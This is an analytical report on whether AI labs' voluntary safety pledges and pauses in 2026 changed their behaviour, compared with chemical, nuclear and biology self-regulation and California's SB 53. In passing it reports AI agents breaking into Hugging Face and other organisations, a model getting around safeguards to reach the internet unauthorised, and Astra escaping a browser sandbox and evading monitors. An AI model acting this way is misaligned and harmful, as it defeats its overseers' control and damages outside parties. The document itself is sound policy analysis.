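OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest case of a company applying a threshold it had written in advance. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, which it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

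OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

By 1 September, OpenAI was satisfied that Astra had crossed the threshold. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company described how the model had broken out of a hardened browser and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. A company determined to launch could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI instead gave its next flagship the highest risk level in its framework. (That level also advertises how capable the model is, so OpenAI got something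 in return.)

OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level, on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first.

The best evidence that the threshold itself mattered comes from two monitoring rules described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The first covers RL training and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The second covers every use of Astra with tools, and OpenAI added it after deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. The break-in can explain the first rule but is a weaker explanation for the second, because Astra was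 not involved. OpenAI might have monitored a stronger model more closely anyway, but it tied the extra rule to the threshold. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI had set its threshold for halting development in advance, but in August it was still defining the safeguards. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their own promises. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces the letter, which cites OpenAI's 2025 promise to "halt further development" at the critical level until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls. That is consistent with the promise if the controls were strong enough, but OpenAI itself decided when they were sufficient. Sanders also quoted the pause promise that Anthropic had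 dropped in February, so rewriting a pledge may not fully free a company from it.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework just as Astra neared the threshold. But the changes OpenAI described in August mostly added requirements, such as stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Comparing the old and new texts would show whether the new text still includes the promise to halt.

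OpenAI released Astra despite some worrying results. It found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and when researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. More reassuringly, in a simulation based on the break-in, Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The framework did not specify how to weigh these findings against each other, so OpenAI's leaders had to decide.

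OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra's cyber features even without a framework, because selling unrestricted access to a better hacking model a few weeks after the break-in would have been a serious legal and political risk. But the framework seems to have affected when OpenAI acted and how much of its internal work it stopped. It also led OpenAI to tell the public about a danger in a model that nobody outside the company could use yet.

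### Pauses that followed incidents

The two-week pause in RL training is harder to attribute to a pledge. OpenAI gave two reasons for its changes that summer, the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the break-in. But in September OpenAI described the pause again and said it had stopped training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), the company did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened. Any developer that discovered such a gap would have good reason to stop and fix it, regardless of what it had pledged.

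The same framework was in force before the break-in, when OpenAI did not monitor all training runs that used tools. The pledge was the same in August, but another failure would probably have had worse consequences by then. In the keep-or-defect condition, a public incident raises *p* because more people are watching, and *L* because customers, courts and legislators are less forgiving the second time.

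*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused again in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said that this pause in training and evaluation came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic, its closest rival, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, around the time of the pause. OpenAI therefore gave up some ground with no assurance that Anthropic would also pause. This counts against the idea that no company will slow down alone, but it shows little about whether pledges cause delays, since OpenAI's statement cites the need for safety and security work and doesn't mention an earlier promise.

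Shortly afterwards, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which lists the decision among the year's safety incidents. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved a public release planned for October.

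Later reports differ on the model's status. The September decision establishes only that OpenAI called off the planned launch, so it is best treated as a postponement of unknown length rather than a permanent withdrawal. Even a postponement probably hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

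OpenAI's earlier promises might have influenced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since its researchers could cite them when they objected. But the company had just disclosed that it could not fully contain its agents, and it would have struggled to defend releasing a model that overstepped its instructions. Altman had also put off OpenAI's stock market listing, citing safety work, which removed one reason to hurry.

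Anthropic's August pauses have a similar explanation. A review of 141,000 test runs found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations. The company then halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The break-ins are enough to explain this response, though Anthropic's policy may have made it easier to organise.

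### Mythos and the advantage of a lead

Anthropic's longest delay came before these incidents. It held Mythos back from February to June because it judged the model too dangerous for the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing in October that the delay probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

The delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. A company can evidently hold back a model for months without an unconditional pledge. Anthropic still promised to delay when it had a significant lead, but it does not seem to have invoked that promise, and Mythos may not have been "highly capable" enough for it to apply.

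Anthropic's lead over its competitors may be a better explanation than its pledges, since the company had less to lose by waiting while it was ahead. The model's ability to attack computer networks also gave Anthropic a strong legal and commercial reason not to sell it to everyone. But Amodei's account, if accurate, is still evidence of restraint, because the company kept waiting as its lead shrank.

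### Amodei's September proposal and who matched it

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had always wanted a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. He had now concluded that companies had to improve their models more slowly as well as invest in safety.

He was worried that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked systems outside their assigned task. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

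1. Each leading company would admit embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk endorsed the essay within an hour, Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was right but the details needed work. Of the three, only Altman promised to copy a specific measure, the embedded evaluators. ABC News reported that he also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

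Industry leaders agreed less about slowing down than it seemed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His position is consistent, since a company can be careful with its own models without agreeing to a common pace, but it gives rivals no commitment to rely on.

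Both companies have since given outsiders access, Anthropic through its arrangement with Accenture and OpenAI through four assessors it announced in November. But thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that evaluators lack the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. At Anthropic, for example, METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

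METR's stay began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, so the September pledge did not cause it. The pledge is more likely to have caused OpenAI's arrangement, because Altman promised it in direct response to a rival and the company then named the assessors. This kind of promise is also the easiest for rivals to match. An evaluator may inconvenience or embarrass OpenAI, but the company can let one in and keep training at full speed.

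### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (getting it to behave as its developers intend). Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. If the improvements are not good enough by January, it will delay pre-training further.

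Amodei said the decision was proactive and was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one. The company continued smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time. According to Scripps News, it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in this race, though it is short compared with the years of work that go into a series of models. According to Freedom Bunker's account of his argument, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a full six-week setback would use up 12% to 23% of the American lead. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2025. At that speed, a six-week delay would forgo about as much progress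 as twelve weeks brought in 2025, at least on the well-specified tasks that METR considered.

No existing rule seems to have required the delay. The September essay may have influenced it, since Amodei had said publicly that companies must slow down and would have looked insincere if he had started the next model on schedule. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, had dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposals were just an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. But a growing belief inside Anthropic that its models were improving too fast could also have led to both the essay and the delay.

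Commercial reasons support the same conclusion. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had recently decided to delay pre-training for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It had a financial reason for at least part of this work, because stolen weights would seriously harm a company about to sell shares. Even so, it could have tried to improve security while training continued. This is the hardest of the year's training pauses to explain as a reaction to an incident, though that depends partly on accepting Amodei's account.

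The dated minutes of the meeting that approved the delay would help show whether a pledge contributed to it. If staff cited the September essay or a safety policy as a reason to wait, a pledge had some effect. If they cited only theft and the planned listing, the company might have waited without a pledge.

The 14-day rule is a smaller experiment. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from speeding out of control, and sees the rule as a first step towards a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

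The rule gives researchers two weeks to study a new model before it influences the next one. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety and which as capability, though the distinction is often unclear. For example, a project that makes a model better at finding its own mistakes might serve both purposes. An embedded evaluator could check which projects used the new model during the wait, but Tech Trenches notes that Amodei did not say anyone would check or publish a log.

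### The sceptical readings

Tech Trenches argues that people outside Anthropic cannot observe the six-week delay, because they did not know the original start date and will not see training begin. The blog still judges that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the delay more credible than a promise in an essay, but it does not show whether Anthropic could have been ready in November.

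The same post points out that Anthropic kept selling new products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and updates to the Fable and Mythos models came out on 9 November, ten days before the listing. These launches show that Anthropic did not slow everything down, and that it protected this year's sales while delaying a model that would earn money later, which was a real sacrifice but a convenient one for a company about to list. The rise of about 7% in its shares on the morning of the November essay is a weaker objection. It suggests that investors were not alarmed, but the prospectus had disclosed the delay a month earlier, so the price may already have reflected it, and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

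Anthropic's position in the race also invites suspicion. Soon after the September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down keeps its lead. This objection applies well to the September proposal but less well to the November delay, because a leader that slows down alone loses some of its lead.

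Other critics think the proposed rules would protect large companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules written for developers with large legal teams let those developers keep later entrants out of the market. He also complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small firms but not a newcomer trying to catch up. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) relays a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas this debate is public and much of the public distrusts the industry.

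The critics got better evidence in October, when Politico reported on a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. An Anthropic policy lead soon promised to change the language on state rules, and in November Amodei said federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed. The company may have changed its mind under criticism, or it may ask for weaker rules in private than in public.

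Some people think the delays were much too short. Geoffrey Irving, whose comments thezvi quotes, argued in August that it was no longer rational for anyone at a leading company to do research on making models more capable. He thought the danger was great enough that a company would benefit from stopping even if no other did, and that its stopping would make it easier for others to follow. So far, there is limited evidence that others would follow. OpenAI followed Anthropic on evaluators, but on the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, OpenAI proposed common standards and announced no delay of its own.

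In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto treats Amodei's concern as sincere but doubts that governments will cooperate. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei had acknowledged the difficulty, writing that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, which would otherwise pull ahead.

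### Why Amodei wants a law

Amodei shares some of his critics' doubts about voluntary restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back". He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and argues that only a law can ensure wide compliance.

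He proposed five principles for such a law. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before they start training it, before they use it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Companies would have to accept embedded evaluators and observe a waiting period before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Regulators could block a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities.

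Anthropic already does something similar to two of these principles voluntarily, but its versions are weaker. Its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei would make compulsory. We would expect this from a company under competitive pressure. If Anthropic alone waited 60 days, rivals would have two months to use their newest models in their own research, while a law that made everyone wait 60 days would set Anthropic back much less relative to its American competitors. On the same day, OpenAI similarly argued that shared standards were essential to avoid putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage.

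OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to build it, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. It did not say who would decide that control was at risk, but as a first test it suggested checking whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. By OpenAI's own account, Astra had done worse on this than the model before it. If such a standard had been in force in September, OpenAI might have had to wait longer to release Astra.

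## Results of voluntary safety programmes in other industries

Researchers studying AI pledges have only a few years of evidence and hardly any non-signatories for comparison. Other industries have made similar promises for decades. Only about a tenth of American chemical companies joined their industry's safety programme, and federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. Researchers can therefore use the non-members to estimate roughly what the members would have done without the programme.

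The American nuclear industry's programme appears to have worked much better, but every utility with a reactor joined it, so there is no comparison group. Scientists have also twice agreed to stop experiments that their rivals could have continued.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to repair its reputation. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to join.

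Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

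King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care grew from 130 to 160 companies between 1990 and 1996, and because these were mostly large, they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox added up each plant's reported emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit that year, given its size and its part of the industry. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

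Responsible Care's members started out dirtier than comparable companies and did not improve faster. In the simplest comparison, they improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up members' progress on emissions, and weak evidence that it slowed them.

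The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. The large improvement among members after they made their promise is therefore weak evidence that the promise caused it. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by turning public attention to the companies outside it. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

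The members' poor results have other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. They may also have done better on matters the study did not measure, such as preparing for emergencies.

### Adverse selection and a shared reputation

*Adverse selection* happens when a programme attracts the participants its organisers least want. If an association cannot keep bad performers out, they have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes them look like the other members. After an accident, a member can also argue that it was following accepted practice. The cleanest company gains less because membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell it apart from the rest. King and Lenox found that worse performers were more likely to join. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to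 join, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name.

If nobody checks a company's work after it joins, the company is also tempted to put less effort into controlling pollution while keeping the protection of membership. Economists call this temptation *moral hazard*.

A company can also benefit from a voluntary programme without joining it. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. The loss shrank because accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. But Barnett and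 King found no sign that members were better protected than non-members, so a company could free-ride on a reputation that others maintained.

The two studies suggest that Responsible Care reassured investors without making its members clean up faster. Members mainly wanted to protect their reputation, and a trade association can do that by changing what people believe about the industry, whether or not the industry changes. AI pledges carry the same risk. Unlike Responsible Care, however, the 2023 White House pledges may have first attracted companies that were already more careful than others in the industry.

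### Whether outside certification helped

Critics of Responsible Care favoured outside checks, and from 2005 the programme required members to get certified by independent auditors. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but do not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies, using data from 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

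The programme may have reduced accidents even before certification began. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants when they instead matched members with similar non-members. The larger figure also depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution affected accidents only by encouraging companies to join, though that pressure might have made companies more careful about safety anyway.

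If membership did reduce accidents but not emissions, the most likely reason is that an accident can wreck a company's own plant and injure its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Members therefore had a selfish reason to use what they learned from one another about preventing accidents.

Andrew King is more optimistic about the reforms in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business. He praises the industry for introducing outside verification and a way to discipline members, and cites a 2005 study in which members were more likely to have environmental management systems. But that study came out in the year certification became compulsory. The two later studies are better evidence on whether certification worked because they follow plants for several years after that.

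The AI companies' promise under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors has a similar weakness. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for controlling risk, but the company can follow that process without becoming safer.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most encouraging example. According to Claims Journal (2010), American utilities set it up after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, notes that utilities cancelled 100 planned plants after the accident and that no new plant got a licence for 32 years, although slower growth in electricity demand also contributed. INPO's founding chairman described every plant operator as "a hostage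 of each other licensee".

INPO's plant inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities. Each plant gets a numerical grade, and the inspectors report to its chief executive in person. The grades are confidential, which probably makes staff more candid with inspectors. But a bad grade can raise what a plant pays the industry's collective insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates and pressure from the rest of the industry among the reasons INPO works. In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems.

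INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignores its peers therefore risks government intervention.

The evidence that INPO made nuclear plants safer is fairly good but circumstantial. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since INPO began, and that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive" than his own agency's. It also cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

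But after 1979 the NRC also tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and some troubled plants closed. Since every utility joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. Serious accidents are also so rare that their absence is weak evidence that INPO improved safety. By Wallace's count, the industry had run for 400 reactor-years without a major event before Three Mile Island.

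Inspectors can also miss a dangerous plant. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. According to UCS (2011), a scientists' group that often criticises the industry, the NRC estimated that the plant had come closer to a meltdown than any other in the country since 1979, yet in April 2002 the NRC rated it among the best performers of the previous year. INPO had not prevented the damage either. In the NRC ratings for 2025, five reactors were in the second of five categories and none were in the bottom three. Those results are reassuring only if the ratings now detect such problems.

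INPO is having trouble attracting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join later, and one adviser said it was "too early" to commit before his company knew what the NRC would require. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer government inspections. If INPO works partly because utilities fear the NRC, its success could lead the government to weaken the oversight that helps make it effective.

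### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer.

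The pause lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. Any laboratory with the right materials could have broken the pause, and the technique was spreading quickly. But Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of it, had signed the letter, so the researchers best placed to get ahead were among those asking for restraint. No breach from those months seems to have become public.

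The pause on recombinant DNA research was short, covered only some experiments, and was due to end with a conference that was already planned. Much of the reward for scientists also depended on publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. Money was at stake too, since Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, but the patent did not require anyone to do the paused experiments.

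Competition caused more trouble later, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977, the San Francisco researchers broke the government's new safety rules by using a piece of bacterial DNA that it had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. This single incident doesn't show that the earlier pause in the same field would have failed if more had been at stake.

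The second pause concerned H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created modified viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Many people feared that the viruses would be released by accident or that someone would copy the work to make a weapon. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals.

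The signatories extended the pause to just over a year and ended it on 23 January 2013. They argued that they had explained the benefits of the work, that governments had had time to review their rules, and that further delay could leave the world less prepared for a natural pandemic. Researchers with American funding, and others in countries that had not settled their rules, were to keep waiting. The signatories' own laboratories were the most likely to break the pause, but they could have lost grants for doing so. Fouchier and Kawaoka also published their original results during the pause, so they still got credit for being first.

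### Comparing the four cases

| | Responsible Care | INPO | DNA pause | H5N1 pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Self-assessment, then certified management systems from 2005 | Inspections by INPO staff and peers | No inspections, but publishing would reveal a breach | The same, with some oversight by funders |
| Penalty | No expulsions in its first decade | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, referral to the NRC | Colleagues' disapproval | Disapproval and possible loss of grants |
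| Number of players | About 1,500 companies, roughly a tenth of them members | Every US nuclear utility | A small but growing number of laboratories | 39 signatories, with fewer laboratories able to do the work |
| Shared harm from one accident | About 1.1% of other companies' share price after Bhopal | A threat to every plant | Possible restrictions on the whole field | Possible restrictions on the whole field, or a pandemic |
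| Prize for defecting | Lower pollution-control costs | Savings on repairs, and more electricity to sell | A discovery some months earlier | The same |

Responsible Care has the poorest record of the four cases. It had the most participants and, before 2005, the weakest checks. INPO had the strongest checks and penalties. The two research pauses held with almost no enforcement, but the scientists were giving up months of work rather than a business. These results fit the keep-or-defect condition, though four cases that differ in so many ways cannot show which difference mattered most.

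### Where the comparison with AI fails

The main difference between AI and these industries is how much a company can gain by neglecting safety. A utility that skipped a repair could sell more electricity for a while, but it usually did not take its neighbour's customers, because regulation limited competition between utilities for much of INPO's history. Safety also often saves utilities money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI company that launches early can take its rival's customers and use the new model to help build the next one. If its managers believe that the first company to build AGI will dominate the industry, they will expect to gain far more from launching early than a chemical company could save on filters.

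It is also unclear whether AI companies are hostages of one another in the way that nuclear plants are. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company issuing the recall. An AI accident might likewise hurt every developer, or customers might switch to a competitor. Researchers could test this by measuring how rivals' share prices move after a serious incident, once enough developers are publicly traded.

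The peer inspections run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would be hard for AI laboratories to copy. Utilities can lend each other inspectors because they have few trade secrets to protect, but an engineer on loan from a rival AI laboratory might learn how to train a better model. Outside evaluators reduce this risk, but they know less about the work than a competitor's engineers would.

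The biologists' pauses are a poor guide for a different reason. Scientists get little credit for secret experiments, but an AI company can train a model in secret and use it to speed up its own research for months before outsiders know it exists.

AI has fewer leading companies than the chemical industry, which should make it easier for each to watch the others, but outsiders have less data with which to judge them. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required companies inside and outside the programme to report the same figures every year, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers publish no comparable measure of how dangerous their models are or how much care they take.

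## How law and contracts make a voluntary pledge enforceable

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety promises, and it can fine a company that breaks its own. Because each company writes its own promises, legislators do not have to decide how much testing is enough, which nobody knows. But a company can also choose to promise little.

Without a law that makes it binding, a pledge on a website is hard to enforce. An American contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, and the public gives a developer nothing for its safety framework. Someone who reasonably relied on the promise and suffered a loss might still have a claim, but few people could prove that.

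A company could turn its pledge into a contract by agreeing, for example, to forfeit $300 million to a university if it releases a frontier model before finishing a stated set of tests. In the earlier hypothetical, where a rival is a month ahead, a forfeit of that size is enough to make the company keep its pledge. But the university would have to be willing to collect, and it might settle for much less if the company funds its research. No leading developer appears to have signed such a contract. The closest thing is OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, which covers OpenAI's charter only loosely.

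### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The law covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but no revenue would therefore not have to publish a framework, even if other developers saw it as their most threatening competitor.

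| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | From 1 January 2026, with a review every year |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the time of release |
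| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Refrain from punishing or silencing whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous internal channel | At all times |

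Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, according to the bill's digest. The company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, but the framework must explain how it does so. The framework must also explain how the company uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally. It has to address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

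The law then requires a large developer to follow its own framework. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The definition of an incident is narrow. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, although one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in may not have qualified.

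The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and can sue if the company retaliates. An engineer who works on something else and notices a skipped test may have to rely on other employment laws.

A $1 million fine is tiny compared with what a company could gain by launching early. In the invented example, where an early launch was worth $200 million, the fine raises the deterrent from $90 million to only $90.4 million. The law could still work by making a breach easier to detect and more embarrassing. If protected whistleblowers doubled the chance of detection to 0.8, and an official finding doubled the reputational damage, the deterrent would rise to about $271 million, and the company would keep its pledge. Nearly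 all of that increase would come from the publicity.

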